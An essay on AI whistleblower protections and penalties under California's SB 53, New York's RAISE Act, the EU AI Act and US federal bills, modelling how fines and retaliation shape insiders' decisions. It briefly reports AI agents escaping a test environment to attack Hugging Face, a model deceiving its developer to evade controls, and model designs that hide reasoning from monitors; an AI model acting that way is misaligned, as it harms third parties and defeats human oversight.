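California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that have used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train an AI model. Only those whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year can be fined. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious incidents within 15 days, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. If an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

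A company that breaks its own framework, hides an incident or misleads the public about catastrophic risk faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the fine. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.02% of that revenue.

SB 53 doesn't reduce the fine for a company that reports its own violation, but hiding an incident can add a second fine. Suppose a company violates its framework and an incident follows. If it reports the incident and the state then discovers the violation, it pays up to $1 million. If it hides the incident and the state discovers both, it pays up to $2 million. At the maximum fines, hiding the incident is cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery is below 50%, and an employee who might report it can raise the chance above that.

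SB 53 gives the strongest protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage risk. They can report a "specific and substantial" danger from a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the company's response. Other employees in California rely on an older state law, which protects reports of any legal violation, including a breach of SB 53.

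Contractors have less protection than employees. An early version of SB 53 covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the Institute for Law and AI, a research group. The final law refers only to employees.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, but with more detailed frameworks and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The state's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in June 2025 allowed up to $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated the fines down before anyone could report a company under the law. New York's general employment law already protects people who report dangers to public health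 or safety.

The EU's AI Act has the heaviest fines. Its safety rules cover companies that have used at least 10²⁵ calculations to train a model available in the EU, unless regulators exempt them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply, while Meta declined and must show compliance another way. Signatories must report serious incidents to the European AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and explain the root cause.

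Under Article 101 of the Act, the European Commission can fine these companies up to 3% of annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers were scheduled to start in August 2026. In November 2025, it proposed postponing other parts of the Act, such as the rules for AI used in hiring, but not these powers.

When it sets a fine, the Commission has to consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted and what the company promised under the code. Article 101 doesn't mention whether the company reported its own violation, but a company that comes forward could still argue that doing so shortened the violation. National authorities that fine companies for other violations of the Act do have to consider self-reporting, under a different article.

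Kodama and Chen explain that, from August 2026, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have enforceable protection against retaliation. Signatories also commit not to retaliate against anyone who tells the authorities about serious risks from their models. An engineer with a Californian contract who writes to the AI Office would depend mainly on that commitment, because California's older law covers violations of state, federal and local rules.

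### Dangers that break no law

LawAI considers California's older law strong but says it has a serious gap because it protects only people who report legal violations, and many of the most serious risks from AI may not break any law. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the same complaint in an open letter calling for a "right to warn".

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives the example of a company whose safety tests show that its new model can plan cyberattacks that cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company releases the model with safeguards that its employees think are easy to get around, and publicly misrepresents the test results. Whether this is illegal is unclear, so an employee who told the government might have no protection.

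SB 53, which became law after Bullock and Arnold wrote, only partly fills this gap. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through one of a few routes such as a cyberattack or loss of control. Tens of millions of dollars is far below that threshold. The employee would have a better case if the company had broken its own published framework, because that would violate SB 53. Protection then depends partly on what the company chose to promise, and vague promises leave employees with fewer violations to report.

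Illinois protects any employee who reports, in good faith, a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety. The employee in the example would probably have more protection there or in New York than in California, where many leading AI companies are headquartered.

### Federal bills

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would apply a similar standard to AI companies nationwide. Employees, former employees and independent contractors could report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security without identifying a broken law. Companies could not use contracts to take this right away. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its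 First Try*, 2026). Grassley tried in September to pass the original bill without a formal vote, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) criticise the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published in July 2026 by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. They object that the bill protects reports of danger only if the company failed to respond "appropriately", a term the bill doesn't define, so a company could point to almost any response as a defence. The bill also covers violations of federal law but not state law, so it wouldn't protect someone merely for reporting a breach of SB 53. Nor would it protect outside researchers who test a company's models.

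Gitau and colleagues also criticise the bill for not including a fine for retaliating against the person who reported. A company that retaliated would have to give the employee their job back, pay double their lost wages with interest and compensate them for other losses, but it would owe the government nothing. For each act of retaliation, though not for the reported danger itself, Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to $10,000 for an individual and up to 1% of worldwide revenue for an organisation. They would also add prison terms of up to one year for managers who deliberately retaliate, or five years in the worst cases.

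Self-reported figures put median engineer pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity (a stake in the company). Courts have not settled whether equity that an employee doesn't yet own counts as lost wages. An award of double pay for a year out of work would be about $1.1 million if all the equity counts, but could be as little as $480,000 if none does.

Counting the equity could make retaliation cost the company more than it saves. In the earlier example, dismissing the insider cut the chance of a penalty from 50% to 10%, and she had a 50% chance of proving retaliation. With a $1 million fine at stake, dismissal saves the company $400,000 on average. It costs $550,000 on average if the equity counts, so the manager doesn't dismiss her. Without the equity it costs $240,000, so he does. The proposed 1% fine for retaliation would make dismissal cost more than it saves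 in either case, since the fine could reach $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. But if the penalty at stake were $150 million, the EU's maximum for that company, dismissal would save $60 million and cost about $26 million, so even the proposed fine might not deter retaliation.

The other main federal proposal began as the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft that included protections for people who report. Its sponsors then split it into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules are in one of these, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, which the US attorney general or participating state attorneys general could enforce. The summary lists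 no protections for insiders.

A daily fine encourages prompt disclosure even without formal leniency. A company would owe up to $10 million for reporting an incident ten days late and up to $100 million for reporting it 100 days late. But a company that has already hidden an incident for months could face a large fine if an insider reports it, which gives the company more reason to silence the insider.

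The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. The company would first get a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. That chance might reassure a loyal insider. Ignoring an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilfully ignoring one would be a crime.

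The table compares the maximum fines for a company with $5 billion in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act figures are for one violation that lasts 30 days.

| Law or proposal | Status | Who could impose or seek the fine | Maximum fine for one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | California's attorney general | $1 million |
| RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | New York's attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million if repeated |
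| EU AI Act | In force | European Commission | $150 million |
| FRONTIER Act, safety rules | Bill | US and participating state attorneys general | $30 million |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Bill | Federal government | $300 million |
| Fine for retaliation | Suggested amendment | US Secretary of Labor | $50 million |

The FRONTIER Act would override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Insiders in California would still have protection for reporting violations, because the state's older law covers federal rules too. It is less clear whether risk staff would keep their right to report dangers that break no law.

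### Rewards

None of these laws and bills would pay insiders for reports about AI safety. The closest proposal is the U.S. Senate's *S. 1473*, which would create an incentive programme for people who report violations of export controls, such as the illegal sale of advanced AI chips abroad. A House member proposed a similar programme in June 2026. Insiders might also qualify for an SEC award if they could show that an AI company had misled its investors.

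Because fines in state law are low, a reward based on the penalty would be small. Even at the SEC's top rate of 30%, the award from a maximum SB 53 fine would be $300,000, just over half a year's pay for the median Anthropic engineer. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting employees who suffer retaliation take ownership of their equity early, which they compare to the SEC's awards. Unlike those awards, this payment wouldn't shrink if the fine for the original wrongdoing became lighter.

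### Lawsuits after harm has happened

The $1 million cap in SB 53 doesn't limit what a company can lose under other laws. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which hundreds of the company's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards.

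California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of its unfair competition law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe a combined $400,000. If it instead counted each misled customer, and there were 100,000 of them, the total would be $500 million. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates, which could cost far more than the fines.

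OpenAI disputes the suit. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the state was singling the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous medical advice. British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI failed to report a school shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Many of these harms fall far below SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. California law may still protect someone who reports such harms if they reasonably believe the company broke a consumer law. If the court accepts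 that unsafe testing can be a public nuisance, more of the dangers that worry AI insiders would violate the law, and the gap LawAI identified would narrow.

An insider can still affect the outcome of a case like California's after the harm is public. The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. An employee who knows about the others could tell the attorney general, which might increase the number of violations the state can prove.

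The possible penalty in these cases rises once harm has happened, whereas a policy of lighter penalties after established harm would lower it. Before July, a lapse in OpenAI's testing might have led to a capped fine under SB 53. Since the attack, the company has faced a claim for its profits as well. The state could still agree to a smaller penalty in a settlement, but employees deciding now whether to report can't count on one. The Justice Department's discounts for disclosure don't bind state attorneys general.

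## Do the models' assumptions hold for people inside AI companies?

Most of the assumptions hold only in part. In the models, an insider knows of wrongdoing that the law already punishes and can estimate the consequences of reporting it. Staff at AI companies often worry about something that hasn't happened yet and may be legal. Many also own shares in their employer, so a halt to its work could cost them far more than a fine would.

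### Harm that hasn't happened yet

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the clearest case of established harm at an AI company. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents and let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, examine its records. OpenAI has also been notifying other organisations affected by its agents, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. An employee who knows more about these incidents is much like the insiders in the models.

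But the insiders who have spoken out have mostly been worried about the future. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would eventually force companies to cut corners. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he also rejects the label of whistleblower because he thinks he only said in public what researchers already discuss in private. A policy of reducing penalties after harm is established would not have helped him, since there was no harm or penalty in his case.

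Some harms would also be hard to trace. OpenAI's reasoning models write out their steps on an internal scratchpad, which staff can read to see what a model is doing. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that in the summer of 2026, workers at some AI companies discussed designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less. Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wanted companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't see. If such a model later took part in an attack, investigators might struggle to show that the design was to blame, because the scratchpad would no longer contain the evidence.

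### Dangers that are legal

If no law forbids a dangerous practice, the penalty, S, is zero, and the gain from reporting in the earlier formula depends only on the value of stopping the harm, the fear of retaliation and the relief of conscience. A lighter penalty can't change an insider's decision to report the practice, and a heavier one can't unless the government also extends the law to cover it.

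In practice, the insider may not know whether S is zero. Bullock and Arnold suggest that after a disaster, an enterprising prosecutor might apply one of the very broad US criminal laws to conduct that had looked legal. They compare AI to the file-sharing service Napster, which launched in 1999, when it was unclear whether its business was legal. By the time the courts decided, new services were using slightly different technology, and the Supreme Court didn't rule against them until 2005. An AI employee who reports a danger early may therefore not know whether the penalty will be zero or very large, so a promise to halve it would mean little to them.

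Legal protection is also weakest for the most common kind of warning. Bullock and Arnold expect that even the proposed federal bill would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms, or disclosures to the media and watchdog groups. A post like Coxon's would probably be unprotected for both reasons.

Some complaints about AI companies involve ordinary violations, such as misleading the public or breaking a published safety framework. The models fit these cases better, and a fine is at least possible.

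### Does anything happen after a report?

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI in October, citing The New York Times (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the events with its new monitors, they flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. The monitoring gap the employees described therefore seems to have been real and at least partly fixable.

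Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, says he told its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned the following April, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance*.

In interviews for *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 campaign by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, current and former employees suspected that using their companies' reporting systems would be ineffective or make their work lives harder.

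Reports that become public succeed more often. AIWI examined six AI and technology cases in which the reporter's name is known. All six people tried internal channels first and then went outside, and in every case the company changed something. One company kept its product but updated some safety features. Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google over research on AI ethics contributed to the creation of the company's responsible AI unit, although Google pushed her out. These cases are public partly because they had an effect, so they probably overstate the chance of success.

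None of this is a penalty. After Coxon's resignation, leaders of rival AI companies agreed within days that development should slow down, though no regulator had accused Anthropic of anything. For many AI insiders, q in the formula should therefore be the chance that a report changes something, and the size of the fine matters mainly if it makes executives more likely to listen.

### What a fine costs an employee with shares

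In the models, a penalty on the company can hurt the insider too. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and an employee holds $10 million of its shares, including $2.5 million that have not vested and that the employee would lose by leaving. The employee owns 0.002% of the company, so if a fine reduces the company's value by exactly the amount of the fine, the employee bears 0.002% of it.

| Event | Cost to the company | Cost to the employee |
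|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for one SB 53 violation | $1 million | $20 |
| Maximum EU fine if revenue is $5 billion | $150 million | $3,000 |
| Halt that cuts the company's value by 5% | $25 billion | $500,000 |
| Dismissal of the employee | Cost of a replacement | $2.5 million |

The valuation is an assumption, but it doesn't affect the comparison much. If the company were worth $1 trillion and the employee's shares were still worth $10 million, the fines would cost the employee half as much and the halt would cost the same.

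Halving the SB 53 fine would save this employee $10, while reducing the chance of dismissal by one percentage point would be worth $25,000. A lighter fine could therefore matter financially to the employee only if it made managers less likely to retaliate, and managers at a $500 billion company have little reason to dismiss someone over a $1 million fine. They would worry more about a halt, bad publicity or a leak of technical secrets, and a smaller fine would not remove any of those risks.

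A halt could also turn colleagues against the reporter. A colleague with $2 million of shares would lose $4 from the SB 53 fine but $100,000 from the halt. OpenAI's staff reacted strongly to a threat to the company in November 2023. After the board dismissed Altman, 95% of them signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. That dispute was over who should run the company, and some people may have signed because everyone around them was signing. But an insider whose report stopped a major project could reasonably expect a similar reaction.

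Staff may also fear losing ground to competitors. Coxon described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. An employee who believes a rival would be less careful may think that stopping their own company would make the world more dangerous. The value of stopping the harm in the formula could then become negative, however small the fine.

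### Retaliation for disputed reasons

Insiders can judge the likelihood of retaliation from what happened to others, but the main AI cases are hard to interpret. In 2024, news broke that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he valued his shares at about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. OpenAI replied that it had never taken away anyone's vested shares and never would, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" and hadn't known about the terms. The company promised to release former employees from them.

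The $1.7 million at risk under these agreements was the same for a petty complaint as for one that could have led to an enormous penalty, so the case doesn't support the idea that heavier penalties provoke more retaliation. The threat may remain despite OpenAI's promise. Bullock and Arnold point out that the law still allowed other companies to propose similar contracts, and that fear of a lawsuit can silence people even if the company would lose.

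The dismissals of October 2026 are more ambiguous. OpenAI began looking for the source after a news site reported on the design of its latest model. Its security team asked three safety researchers, Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The team was interested in their messages to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

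OpenAI's research leaders said that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the company does not fire anyone for raising concerns. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they also described a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had disclosed. OpenAI told NPR that the violations happened more than once and went beyond contact with outside evaluators.

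The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company and that OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about the proposal on model design, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, says the company told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the news site.

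Colleagues who can't tell which account is true have to allow for both when deciding whether to raise a concern. Suppose an employee thinks that contacting an outside evaluator carries a 2% risk of dismissal if OpenAI's account is right and a 30% risk if the researchers' account is right. If she finds the accounts equally likely, her overall risk is 16%, an expected loss of $400,000 if she has $2.5 million in unvested shares. If OpenAI's evidence made her 90% sure of its account, the risk would fall to about 5% and the expected loss to $120,000. OpenAI says that it generally keeps employment matters private, which protects the people concerned but leaves others unable to tell which account is true. Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to raise safety concerns.

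The dismissals provide no evidence about whether lighter penalties help. None of the three is known to have told a regulator about a violation that carried a known penalty, and even by their own account, the company was reacting to advocacy and outside contacts.

Other disputes follow the same pattern. In 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, but he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document. In early 2026, it dismissed a safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male coworker, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. A law against retaliation is hard to enforce when the employer gives another reason for each dismissal, and in any one case that reason may be true.

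Some people leave before a company can retaliate. At least four senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI left publicly in one week of February 2026, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One of them, Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, published a two-page letter. Coxon resigned two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still holds shares in OpenAI. These resignations show that some staff will give up money to speak freely, but not whether they would have stayed and reported a violation if the penalty had been smaller, because most of them were objecting to the direction of a company or the whole industry.

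Stating an opinion seems safer than sharing information. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts that before his dismissal Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both lead safety research at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon's description of what AI developers believe, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. But a regulator can rarely prove a violation from opinions alone, so a useful report usually involves sharing information, the riskier step.

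Retaliation can also be too slight to prove. One insider told AIWI that using official channels would probably lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" instead of dismissal. In a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in a meeting about a concern because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing shares (Mousicos 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). The survey doesn't show how many insiders hide wrongdoing, because the concerns included accuracy and capability as well as safety, and speaking in a meeting is a much smaller step than reporting a violation. But the leading reasons suggest that staff think more about their own careers than about what would happen to a wrongdoer.

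Better figures may come from an anonymous survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University. It asks staff at six leading AI companies what stops them from speaking up. To be useful on penalties, it would need to ask what penalty they expect and whether a different one would change their minds.

### Staying anonymous in a small team

Some channels let people report anonymously, which would make the chance of retaliation matter less. OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline since at least 2024, and California now requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Most of the well-known whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied used their own names, but people who stay anonymous are less likely to become well known.

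In AI research, the content of a report can reveal who wrote it. Balesni shared Greenblatt's proposal in an internal OpenAI channel with about two dozen members, including the chief scientist. If a detail from such a group reached a regulator, an employer that suspected everyone equally would give each member about a 4% chance of being the source. If only three members had criticised the company in public, the employer would probably suspect them first, and they are also the members most likely to report.

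Tools that protect privacy can also create suspicion. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited the two men's use of disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, as a reason for dismissing them. Korbak calls using disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

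Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI's internal reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Four AI companies told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that their policies protect people who report in good faith without being certain of a violation. But in 2025, five of the six companies that AIWI examined had not published their policies, and one insider said that even asking about the procedure felt uncomfortable.

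Outside evaluators who work inside a company could make employees' reports harder to trace. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and told employees to share information with them, except for categories such as model designs. If evaluators are examining everything, their findings don't prove that an employee talked. A regulator gets the same advantage by inspecting some companies that nobody has reported. But the advantage depends on what the evaluators may publish, and METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings from a pilot of similar access.

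### Speaking as a group

Employees can also reduce the risk by acting together. In 2024, nine current and former OpenAI employees were among the group behind the "right to warn" letter, which called on AI companies to end agreements that stop staff from criticising them and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. Several current OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to Kokotajlo. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and that employees already had ways to express concerns.

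The letter "Pacing the Frontier" drew far more signatures in July 2026. Its signers asked for government support of an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Wang counted 1,386 signers and guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of staff at the leading AI companies, which would put total staff at roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

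Signing was much less risky than reporting a violation. The signers revealed no secrets and accused no particular employer, and a company could hardly dismiss a tenth of its researchers. Wang signed and later lost her job, but there is no evidence that she lost it because she signed, and OpenAI denies that her views were the reason. The request also removed the worry about falling behind competitors, because a slowdown that applies to every company doesn't put a rival ahead.

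The number of signers is therefore weak evidence of how many would report their own employer. The letter could still make reporting easier by showing worried staff how many colleagues agree with them. In the earlier surveys, police officers who expected their colleagues to report were much more willing to do so too.

### Lighter halts and heavier fines

The case for lighter penalties is strongest for staff who believe in their company's mission. Suppose an employee values stopping a dangerous test at 40 points but thinks that halting all of the company's work would help a careless rival, which she counts as a loss of 60. Her report has an even chance of success, and she expects to lose 10 points on average through retaliation. If success means a general halt, she expects to lose 20 points overall by reporting. If success means stopping only the dangerous test, she expects to gain 10 points,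 so she reports.

A regulator could encourage her to report by announcing in advance that it will start with the narrowest order that removes the danger. She cares about the scope of the halt, and a smaller fine would make almost no difference to her. But some insiders want the whole programme to stop, and they would have less reason to report if they expected a narrow order. Twenty members of Congress also wanted a broad halt, and asked OpenAI in October to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. A regulator also can't sensibly promise a narrow order before it knows how serious the danger is.

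Small fines can make a report seem pointless. Suppose that reporting carries a 10% risk of dismissal, which would cost an employee her $2.5 million of unvested shares, and a 50% chance of a $1 million fine for the company. On average, she loses $250,000 and the company loses $500,000. Her loss is half the company's, although the company is worth 50,000 times as much as her shares. Someone who wants the company to face consequences could easily decide that reporting isn't worth it, especially after hearing that executives ignored earlier warnings.

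Raising the fine to $150 million would cost her another $2,980 if it were imposed, so it would do little to deter loyal staff from reporting, unless the company responded by cutting jobs. It could give executives more reason to listen to the first internal warning. The main objection is that it could also give them more reason to silence anyone who might then go to a regulator. The sense that reporting is futile may also come from doubts that anyone will investigate, which a larger fine doesn't remove.

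The case for heavier penalties looks stronger to me for fines of the size AI companies face in the US, because cutting such fines saves insiders almost nothing. The case for lighter penalties is more convincing for halts. No experiment has tested either claim on AI staff. A simple one would describe the same unsafe test to employees of several companies and ask whether they would report it. It would vary whether a report would lead to a $1 million fine, a $150 million fine, a narrow order or a general halt.
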